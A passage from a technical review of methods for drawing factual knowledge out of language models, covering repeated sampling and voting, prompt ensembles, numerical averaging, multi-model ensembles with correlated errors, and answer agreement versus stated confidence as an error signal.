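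Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the test questions without the correct answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority vote. Its average accuracy on the six benchmarks reached 56.1%, compared with 35.2% after training on other questions with correct answers. Training a model to give its most common answers should make it about as accurate as a vote, and voting had barely helped. The training may also have changed which answers were most common, but a gain this large needs independent replication.

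### Predicting the gain from two samples

How much voting helps depends on how a model's correct answers are spread across the questions. A model that is right 70% of the time might always get the same 70% of questions right, and then voting changes nothing. If instead it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote among three samples is right 78.4% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two samples per question can help to distinguish these cases, provided that someone has marked the answers. Let μ be the share of all samples that are correct, and ν the share of questions for which both samples are correct. With three votes, a majority will be correct for a share of questions between

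ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

If the model gets a question right with probability q, at least two of three votes are correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. The average of q is μ and the average of q² is ν, so only the average of q³ is unknown. μ and ν restrict it to a range, and the ends of that range give the two limits.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether two questions asked the same thing in 6,144 cases, answering each case twice. Both answers were right in 2,868 cases, one was right in 2,310, and neither was right in 966. The average accuracy of a single answer (μ) is therefore 65.5%, and the share of cases with both answers right (ν) is 46.7%. From these figures, the majority of three answers should be right between 67.2% and 73.5% of the time, a gain of 1.7 to 8.0 points over a single answer. After allowing for sampling error, Liu puts the gain at 0.7 points or more. When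 he drew a third answer for 1,024 of the cases, the gain was 3.2 points.

The method is less useful for difficult factual questions. Liu tested it mainly on judgements with two possible answers, where the winning answer needs more than half the votes. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half, so the lower limit still holds but the upper one does not. The lower limit guarantees an improvement only if μ is above 50%. Gekhman and colleagues' models were right in only 13.3% of their samples on average. Voting raised their accuracy to 22.0%, but Liu's method could not have guaranteed any gain.

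Voting can also improve accuracy and still do worse than asking once. In another of Liu's tests, Phi-4-mini answered at a high temperature with randomly varied wording, and a vote among three samples raised its accuracy by 4.7 points to 81.2%. On the same examples, a single reply to a direct question was right 84.3% of the time.

### Sampling after thinking

Thinking before each answer can help a model give correct answers that it rarely gives without thinking, even over many samples. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions about relations between entities, and drew up to 100 samples for each question. Coverage was consistently higher with thinking, and the gap often widened with more samples. For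 Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA questions, thinking nearly doubled coverage at some sample sizes.

In one experiment to test why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This raised the accuracy of a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set, compared with no thinking. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the model apparently used the extra tokens for further computation. But on SimpleQA the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens, and meaningless text never helped as much as real thinking.

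The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted these facts from the thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in coverage. But the model can also invent facts while thinking, and when it did, its answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

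Some of the extra coverage could still be luck, because a model that lists candidate answers while thinking may guess more widely. But thinking also made single answers more accurate, which wider guessing would not do. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that greater variety could not fully explain the benefit in most models trained to think.

Fan and colleagues found that thinking gave Qwen3 models no better coverage for the same number of thinking tokens, but that does not necessarily contradict the result above. Thinking can recover more facts per sample without recovering more per token, because a fixed number of tokens allows many more short attempts than long ones. Fan and colleagues also prompted the models to do some reasoning even when the thinking mode was off.

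### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Sampling can also help estimate how much more a model would produce if asked more times. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia, and merged different names for the same theorem.

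The estimate depends on how many theorems appeared only a few times. Let nₛ be the number that appeared exactly s times. If each theorem turns up independently at its own constant rate, then t times as many further queries should reveal about

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

new theorems. For an equal number of further queries (t = 1), this is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ and so on. But Li and colleagues used t = 100, which corresponds to three million further queries. At that distance the terms become so large that small accidents in the counts would swamp the result. They therefore used a smoothed version that keeps only the first k counts and shrinks their weights:

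N̂ = Σₛ₌₁ᵏ hₛnₛ, where hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s).

Here Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). With t = 100 and k = 6, the estimate is about 5.8n₁ − 14.3n₂ + 19.0n₃ − 14.2n₄ + 5.7n₅ − 0.9n₆. Suppose 60 theorems appeared once, 40 twice, 30 three times, 24 four times, 20 five times and 17 six times. The estimate is then about 101 new theorems. If 45 theorems instead of 40 had appeared twice, it would be only about 30.

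| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues find the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data. The other rows make it hard to treat these totals as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly knows more mathematics than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, yet its estimated total is less than a sixth as large. The method counts only the theorems that this prompt would eventually bring out, and Claude probably gave much the same list each time.

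Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting the hidden part. The predictions were accurate, but they went only as far as t = 3, and the published totals use t = 100. The researchers also observed that the estimates level off at around t = 80. This isn't evidence that few theorems remain to be found beyond that point, because the formula levels off whatever the data contain. When k is fixed and t grows, the weights approach constants, which for k = 6 are 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1.

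The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because each reply lists 20 names and naming one theorem may make the model more likely to name another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a theorem's name is a low standard for knowing it. The estimate is best understood as a forecast of what more sampling with the same prompt would yield. It gives little information about facts that the prompt almost never elicits but a different question might elicit immediately.

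## Do different prompts or different models recover more?

A different prompt can recover facts that repeated sampling misses, and a second model can supply facts that the first never learned. But most of the evidence that changing the prompt helps comes from models several years old. In a large test on newer models, ordinary rewording made no measurable difference.

### Why a new prompt can do more than another sample

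Repeated sampling draws from the same probabilities each time, so if a model's most likely answer is wrong, it stays the most likely. Rewording the prompt changes the model's input, so the model computes new probabilities. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word. The researchers asked it which company makes DirectX, a set of Windows software components. The correct answer is Microsoft.

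| Prompt | Probability of "Microsoft" | Probability of "Intel" |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 0.110 | 0.346 |
| ___ released the DirectX | 0.170 | at most 0.041 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 0.108 | 0.100 |

With the first prompt, "Intel" would win a vote among any large number of samples, while "Microsoft" comes first with either of the others. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model learns different facts in different contexts, so a prompt may fail because it is too different from the sentences where the model learned the fact. If so, a score from one prompt is only a lower limit on what the model knows.

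### Averaging over prompts

To find better prompts, Jiang and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, and kept the words that link them ("was born in"). They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. For each type of fact, they ranked the resulting prompts by accuracy on a training set of known facts and averaged the log-probabilities from the best K:

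s(y) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln P(y | x, tᵢ),

where x is the subject, tᵢ is the i-th prompt and y is a possible answer. The answer with the highest s wins.

Averaging log-probabilities can select a different answer from averaging probabilities. Over the three DirectX prompts, the average log-probability is −2.07 for "Microsoft" and no higher than −2.18 for "Intel", so "Microsoft" wins. If we average the probabilities, "Intel" wins with at least 0.149 against 0.129, because the first prompt favours it so strongly. Averaging logarithms penalises an answer that any one prompt makes very unlikely, and Jiang and colleagues found that it worked better.

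A more elaborate version learns a weight for each prompt from the training facts. The table gives accuracy on 41 types of fact from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Each figure is the best among the several sets of prompts the researchers tried, which inflates the accuracy in every row except the first.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
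| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Plain average of the top three or five | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| Average with learned weights | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one prompt correct | 52.6% | 56.1% |

For BERT-large, most of the improvement came from finding one better prompt, and plain averaging added only another 1.2 points. The last row resembles coverage in repeated sampling, because an answer counts as correct if any of dozens of prompts happens to produce the right word.

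Some of the gain probably reflects better guessing. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scores 22.0%, and more than half of the answers about people's native languages are "French". Weights fitted to known facts can favour prompts that bring out these common answers. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the best ensemble's gain over hand-written prompts shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8 for BERT-base, and from 11.6 to 5.0 for BERT-large. The ensembles still beat the hand-written prompts on a harder version of the test that leaves out facts a model can guess from a name.

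Other gains may come from grammar. Accuracy on people's religions rose by 60 points when the prompt changed from "is affiliated with the ___ religion" to "who converted to ___". An expected answer such as "Islam" fits the second blank but not the first. The model may already have encoded the right religion but completed the first prompt with an adjective such as "Islamic".

*Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with prompts from AutoPrompt, an algorithm that searches for the string of tokens that works best. The prompts it finds are often close to nonsense, such as "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in" for a person's place of death. The paper tested one copy of BERT with a combination of prompts found on other copies, which differed only in the random seed used for training. Learned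 weights raised accuracy from 39.4% to 42.4% with these prompts, and from 35.2% to 39.2% with Jiang and colleagues' prompts.

Combining prompts helped in both cases, but one good automatic prompt did as well as an ensemble of natural ones. Automatic prompts can also work poorly on a model they weren't made for. With AutoPrompt's prompts for BERT-base, BERT-base answered correctly 50.1% of the time, but GPT-2 did so only 4.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% using the hand-written prompts.

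### Examples instead of a question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that searching for prompts can introduce extra information. For example, one of Jiang and colleagues' successful prompts for the position a person holds was "is elected ___", which rules out "professor" before the model has recalled anything about the person.

Their alternative replaces the question with a list of examples. To get Einstein's year of birth, they give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. The model needs many pairs to work out what is being asked. After one example, Llama 2 7B continued a list of Nobel laureates with "2007" instead of Peter Grünberg's year of birth, 1939, but it got the year right after four. Wu and colleagues used 50 examples in their main tests.

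The table compares this method's results with those of prompts from the earlier work, averaged over four open models and 12 types of fact. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to give the right answer a higher probability than any of 99 others.

| Input | Open-ended accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, no question | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Human-written prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
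| Mined prompts | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The new method's advantage over human-written prompts is 16 points when the model writes freely but only 7 when it is given answers to compare. More than half of the 16-point advantage may therefore come from showing the model what an answer should look like. The comparison also favors the new method because Wu and colleagues picked three prompts of each kind at random instead of using the best ones or an ensemble.

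Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples, and probably not from leaving out the question. For facts about which network first broadcast a programme, accuracy was about the same or slightly lower when Wu and colleagues put a worded prompt between the two halves of every example. The examples also need to be true. Mixing invented people into the list barely affected the model's other answers, but giving real laureates the wrong birth years made the correct years much less probable.

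### Rewording on newer models

The models in these experiments were trained mainly to continue text, and an awkward prompt could easily confuse them. Current models have had extensive training in answering questions, so rewording a clear question may matter less. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on questions written once in language close to the Wikipedia source and once in a conversational style. For example, one version of a question about a Scottish band mentions "three former members of Friends Again", and the other "three guys from Friends Again". The researchers ran 104 comparisons, covering each model with and without thinking on four pairs of question types, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

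This is some evidence against the idea that a model can recall a fact only when the prompt is worded like the fact's source. If that were common, the questions that borrowed Wikipedia's phrases should have done better.

Paraphrase ensembles could still help despite this result, because the tests compared overall success rates, not which questions each wording got right. Suppose two wordings each get 70 questions out of 100 right, but only 60 of those questions are the same. Together they produce a correct answer for 80 questions, whereas a second wording would add nothing if all 70 were the same. The tests could also have missed a small difference in success rates. If they treated the two wordings as separate samples, a gap of up to about five points might not have been significant after such a strict correction.

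*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording a question can change individual answers in modern chat models. In its test, one model reworded 599 school science questions and another answered them. The questions were multiple-choice and often require some reasoning, so they are not a clean test of recall. Changed answers are also not necessarily better. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deliberately generates paraphrases that confuse a model, using double negatives and archaic language, among other devices, and an ensemble that includes such wordings could easily do worse than asking the original question alone.

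It is unclear whether paraphrasing a question would work better than sampling the same wording an equal number of times. An updated version of Jiang and colleagues' experiment could test this by giving a frontier model ten natural wordings of each closed-book question and comparing the combined answer with ten samples from one wording.

The evidence is much better for changes that go beyond wording. In the same study, GPT-5 could complete the source passage for many facts that it failed to give when asked a bare question. The direction of the question also matters. For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models failed to recall, they answered both direct questions correctly and missed only the reverse.

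Both remedies are hard to use in practice. Someone who doesn't know the answer rarely has the passage that leads up to it, and can't ask the direct question without already knowing the answer to the reverse one. A user who wants to know which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club could get around the second problem by asking for a list of likely bands, then asking in separate prompts where each played its first gig. This works only if the list includes the right band.

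### Averaging numerical answers

Another kind of ensemble is possible for dates, populations and other numbers, because several wrong answers can average out to something close to the truth. Francis Galton described the classic case, a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in 1907. According to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the middle half of the 787 guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off.

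Averaging removes only the errors that differ between guesses. Write the error of the i-th estimate on question q as

b + u_q + eᵢ,

where b is a bias that affects every question, u_q is an error that all the estimates share on this question, and eᵢ is particular to one estimate. If s² is the combined variance of u_q and eᵢ, and r is the fraction of it that comes from u_q, then r is also the correlation between estimates. The mean squared error of an average of n estimates is

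b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Suppose a model dates events six years too late on average, with s = 10 years and r = 0.5. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 11.7 years for one estimate and 9.5 years for the average of ten. Averaging more estimates could not reduce it below 9.3 years. With no bias and no shared error, the average of ten would have a typical error of 3.2 years.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) identifies the middle term, u_q, as what limits aggregation when small models roughly estimate unknown quantities. The same problem affects people. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that purely statistical explanations of accurate crowds assume unbiased guesses, and argues that crowds look so accurate mainly because their successes get the attention.

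The choice of average also matters. If three guesses at a town's population are 10,000, 12,000 and 1 million, the mean is about 341,000 but the median is 12,000. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) sampled 30 estimates from each model for each of 15 questions about numbers of marbles. A crowd-style method of combining the samples was the best of four methods for every model. With GPT-3.5, its normalised error was 0.64, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.73 to about 1,588, probably because of a few wild guesses. With GPT-4, its error was 1.00 and the others ranged from 1.04 to 1.29, but these differences are within the margin of error.

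Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than asking for each separately, but it is less dependable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested asking for five estimates at once and found that this did not consistently remove bias. The model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so the five are not independent.

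Discussion can improve on averaging alone because it changes the estimates themselves. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), averaging 12 estimates that models had agreed on in discussion gave a much smaller error than averaging 36 that models had made separately. Showing the models one another's numbers without a discussion also helped, but less. The published p-values are as small as 10⁻⁸³, but at least some of them compare crowds resampled from the same data, so they are little evidence that the result would hold for other questions. Discussion can also spread mistakes. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which studied models with up to 9 billion parameters, some groups confidently agreed on false claims.

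All of these experiments concern estimation. For an exact fact, an average may be close but wrong. If half of a model's samples date a treaty to 1912 and half to 1932, the mean is 1922, a year the model never proposed. And when a model knows a number, its answers vary little, so averaging them changes little. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* had models simulate many different people answering questions such as how many bones an adult has. With the most advanced model, a majority of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions.

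### Combining different models

Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that a model's accuracy on an arbitrary fact is limited by the information that training left in its parameters. Rewording the prompt doesn't raise that limit unless the new prompt itself reveals something about the answer. A second model can help where rewording can't, because if it was trained on other data, it may contain a fact that the first one lacks.

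In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If the two are equally accurate, each is the only one to be right on about 10% of questions, so always choosing the right model when they differ would add about 10 percentage points to the accuracy of either. But this requires knowing which model to believe, and on questions where only one model was right, even probes on a model's own activations were barely better than chance.

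Wu and colleagues also report that models differ widely in what they know, even within a family. By their count, Llama 2 70B knew only 80.1% of the facts that Llama 2 7B knew. This is hard to believe, because the larger model chose the right answer for 84.6% of all the facts, so it would have to do worse on facts the smaller model knew than on facts in general. The same oddity appears in all six families they compare. The overlap was probably larger than they report, which would mean an ensemble has less to gain.

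Voting among models avoids having to choose one, but it works only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Both leaderboards use versions of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
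|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose three models vote on a question and only one is right. The other two outvote it whenever they pick the same wrong option. On a test like Helm, this would happen a third of the time if they picked among the wrong options at random, but about 60% of the time at the average rate in the table.

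Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a question, they were only 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer, after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect. By their regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Two apparently unrelated models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

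Some of this agreement may not reflect shared false beliefs. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they chose at random. Faulty answer keys would also raise measured agreement, and could help explain why better models agree more. If the key is wrong and two strong models both pick the truly correct option, they are counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of strong models' remaining "errors". Open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers, so models probably agree on errors less often there.

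The best evidence for combining models comes from reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate solutions to each problem from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and used agreement across several models to choose one. This beat a vote among Qwen's own answers on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 20 points. The paper attributes the gain to models making different errors. It also identifies a minimum error rate, set by the mistakes that the models share.

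On factual questions that floor seems to be high. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested ways of polling for the most popular answer on five benchmarks. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently another version of the same work, reports this result both when one model is asked many times and when many models are asked. It also finds that the models often make the same mistakes, as one would expect if they learned the same misconceptions from much the same text. Models that make slips in a long calculation have no such reason to reach the same wrong number.

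### What a correct pool shows about its members

A correct answer from a pool of models may not show that any one of them had learned the fact. If three models estimate a town's population at 40,000, 50,000 and 75,000, their average is 55,000, which could be exactly right even though no model gave that number.

Models that exchange messages can also answer questions when each model knows only some of the facts needed. Zhao and colleagues ask which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. If one model knows only the year he died and another knows only the albums' release dates, they could answer correctly together but not alone.

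A vote is slightly more informative, because at least one model must have given the winning answer. That model may still have been guessing, and a larger pool is more likely to include a model that guesses correctly.

Prompt ensembles have less of this problem because every answer comes from the same model. A correct result is evidence about that model, provided that the prompts and the weights given to them did not supply the answer. To find out whether one model in a mixed pool stored a fact, researchers have to test that model separately, for example by checking whether it can complete a passage like the ones Calderon and colleagues used.

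## Can agreement among answers replace stated confidence?

Agreement among a model's answers can often replace its stated confidence as a warning of likely errors when a question has one right answer. It fails when the model keeps repeating the same mistake, and it misleads when several answers are right. Researchers have also trained models to state more informative confidence. Stating confidence takes far less computation per question than sampling ten answers, but the training improves calibration less on unfamiliar kinds of question.

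### From answers to a score

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, and the answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 once different wordings of the same answer are merged. The largest group's share is 0.7, which is the answer frequency used throughout this report. The other common score is the entropy over the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats,

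where pᵢ is the share of group i, and a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of 2.30.

Each answer has its own share, which is 0.1 for the answer given only once. Entropy describes the whole set, so it is 0.80 whichever answer the user sees. It also depends on how the minority answers are divided, so groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same largest share but an entropy of 0.94. Entropy has to be converted to a probability before its calibration can be checked. Both scores are rough with only ten samples, since seven matching answers are compatible with a true frequency from about 0.35 to 0.93.

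Kuhn and colleagues (2023) used a second language model to check whether answers imply or contradict each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would be grouped together instead of counting as disagreement. They called the resulting measure *semantic entropy*, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* paper. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy ranked TriviaQA questions by how little probability a model gave to the right answer. Across six open models, the scores, which are interpreted like an AUROC, ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

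Disagreement among a model's answers is firmer evidence about its accuracy than agreement is. If a question has only one right answer, a model that splits its answers 70–20–10 can be right at most 70% of the time, whereas a model that always gives the same answer could be right every time or never. Tomov and colleagues prove that agreement (low entropy) is still probably a good sign if the model's average loss is small, because such a model can't often be confidently wrong.

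### Agreement, self-assessment and stated confidence

Direct comparisons of answer agreement and stated confidence have had mixed results. Answer frequency tracked accuracy better on SimpleQA, but Tian and colleagues mostly found stated confidence better calibrated. A newer method uses the sampled answers to help the model judge its own answers.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, start with the model's greedy answer, sample eight more and group the answers by meaning. Each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question. For "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", the options might be Paris, Rome, Berlin and "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model then gives to the letter of its original answer. If only the original answer is on the list, the method reduces to P(True).

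The table gives the range of AUROCs across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Same, without grouping | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| P(True) | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |

Showing the model its own alternative answers helps, as it did when Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses. Grouping answers that mean the same thing also matters, probably because the model otherwise splits its probability among different wordings of one answer.

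The method also had better Brier scores than both P(True) and semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On TriviaQA, the method scored 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for rescaled semantic entropy.

Cao and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence, so their results show how to improve on agreement and P(True) but don't measure how much either beats a stated percentage. Their method also needs access to the models' option probabilities, which post-training can distort. At least four of the seven models had no post-training.

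Agreement and stated confidence can also be combined into one score, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested such a combination as a baseline for Mistral 7B in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Adding stated confidence to a self-consistency score raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.673 to 0.731, but lowered its average AUROC over eight datasets from 0.615 to 0.584.

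### When a model repeats its mistake

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement is perfect and useless. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compare the model's answers with those of other models. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measure the similarity s between pairs of answers. They then compute

- own variability = 1 − (average s between the model's own answers)
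- total uncertainty = 1 − (average s between its answers and the other models' answers)
- disagreement = total uncertainty − own variability.

To simplify, let s be 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model always answers "BMW" to the question about the Volvo B58, and half of the other models' answers are "BMW". Its own variability is 0, but disagreement and total uncertainty are both 0.5. If this model and all the others split their answers evenly between "BMW" and "Volvo", its own variability and total uncertainty are both 0.5, and disagreement is 0.

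Hamidieh and colleagues present a model's total uncertainty as the variability among its own answers plus its disagreement with a comparison group. By their definitions, however, the variability cancels out, so the total measures only how much the model's answers differ from the group's.

The main experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the amount of computation equal, the researchers computed a model's own variability from ten of its answers, and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models. The first three rows below are averages over those models, calculated from the published results.

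| Questions | AUROC, own variability | AUROC, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Total uncertainty did better for all five models on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The gain on Natural Questions came almost entirely from Qwen2.5 7B, whose AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.703. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on that dataset, falling from 0.808 to 0.713. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions, which gives an AUROC of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.04, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any one figure.

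Among the 5% of answers that varied least when a single model was sampled repeatedly, pooled over all ten datasets, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is the most useful result for a user, because sampling one model can't reveal these confident errors.

Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* quotes Hamidieh as saying that using models from different companies worked best, beating more complex ways of choosing them. But Kim and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that using models from different developers does little to prevent shared errors, and Claude's 0.58 on SimpleQA is only slightly better than chance.

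### When several answers are right

Answers can also disagree because the question has more than one correct answer. Tomov and colleagues compare two questions about diabetes. The question of which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin, while the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several. A model that knows a great deal about diabetes might still give varied answers to the second question.

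Researchers usually call these two sources of uncertainty *aleatoric* and *epistemic*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a real spread of correct answers, which more learning would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more learning could reduce. Researchers do not use the words consistently. Hamidieh and colleagues call the variability of one model's answers aleatoric, even when the question has a single right answer that the model doesn't know. *Position* (2025) finds conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including disagreement between possible models and distance from well-established training data.

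Tomov and colleagues make the distinction precise. If p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, then

−Σ p\*ᵢ ln pᵢ = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

The left side is total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is H(p\*), the entropy of the true answers. The epistemic part is KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\*ᵢ ln(p\*ᵢ/pᵢ), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

For the model whose answers divide 70–20–10, the aleatoric part is 0.80 and the epistemic part is 0 if the true answers divide in the same way. If the only right answer is the one the model gives 10% of the time, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The model's answers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those answers can distinguish the cases. An ensemble has the same problem. Three models might each consistently give a different answer because two of them are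 wrong, or because all three answers are right.

To test this on real questions, the researchers estimated p\* by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, so p\* is roughly 35%, 36% and 29%. They built two datasets this way, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. The table shows how well different methods ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is again chance. The ranges cover six models.

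| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All three methods did much worse when questions had several answers. The proofs explain why sampling and ensembles failed, but not why probes did. Tomov and colleagues infer that activations hold no further signal about epistemic uncertainty, but their tests were too narrow to show this. The probes read activations only at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and on MAQA\* they did slightly better than semantic entropy.

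The study's standard is also one that few users would apply. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question is always right, but it would count as highly uncertain under the study's measure, because it never says "fuel" or "oxygen" and its distribution is therefore very far from p\*. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct would be satisfied with this model.

Agreement does better by that ordinary standard. On the original AmbigQA, which mixes ambiguous and unambiguous questions, Hamidieh and colleagues found that a model's own variability separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.72. When a question has several right answers, the main danger for a user is a false alarm, in which low agreement makes correct answers look doubtful. If a model names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, each answer gets a share of only about a third,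 even though all three are correct.

### Training a model to report its own consistency

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could learn to state what those samples would show. Cacioli tried this with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose stated confidence on trivia was almost always near the maximum. He registered his plan, including the conditions for stopping, before collecting any evaluation data.

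He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and counted how many were correct. The count set the confidence the model should learn to state: 5% for no correct answers, 15% for one, and so on up to 95% for ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that percentage. Under the original plan, he used only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on errors.

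The attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same percentages shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format alone did not explain the improvement. Cacioli describes the finding as exploratory. He made this change after seeing the first result and tested it on one model with one random seed.

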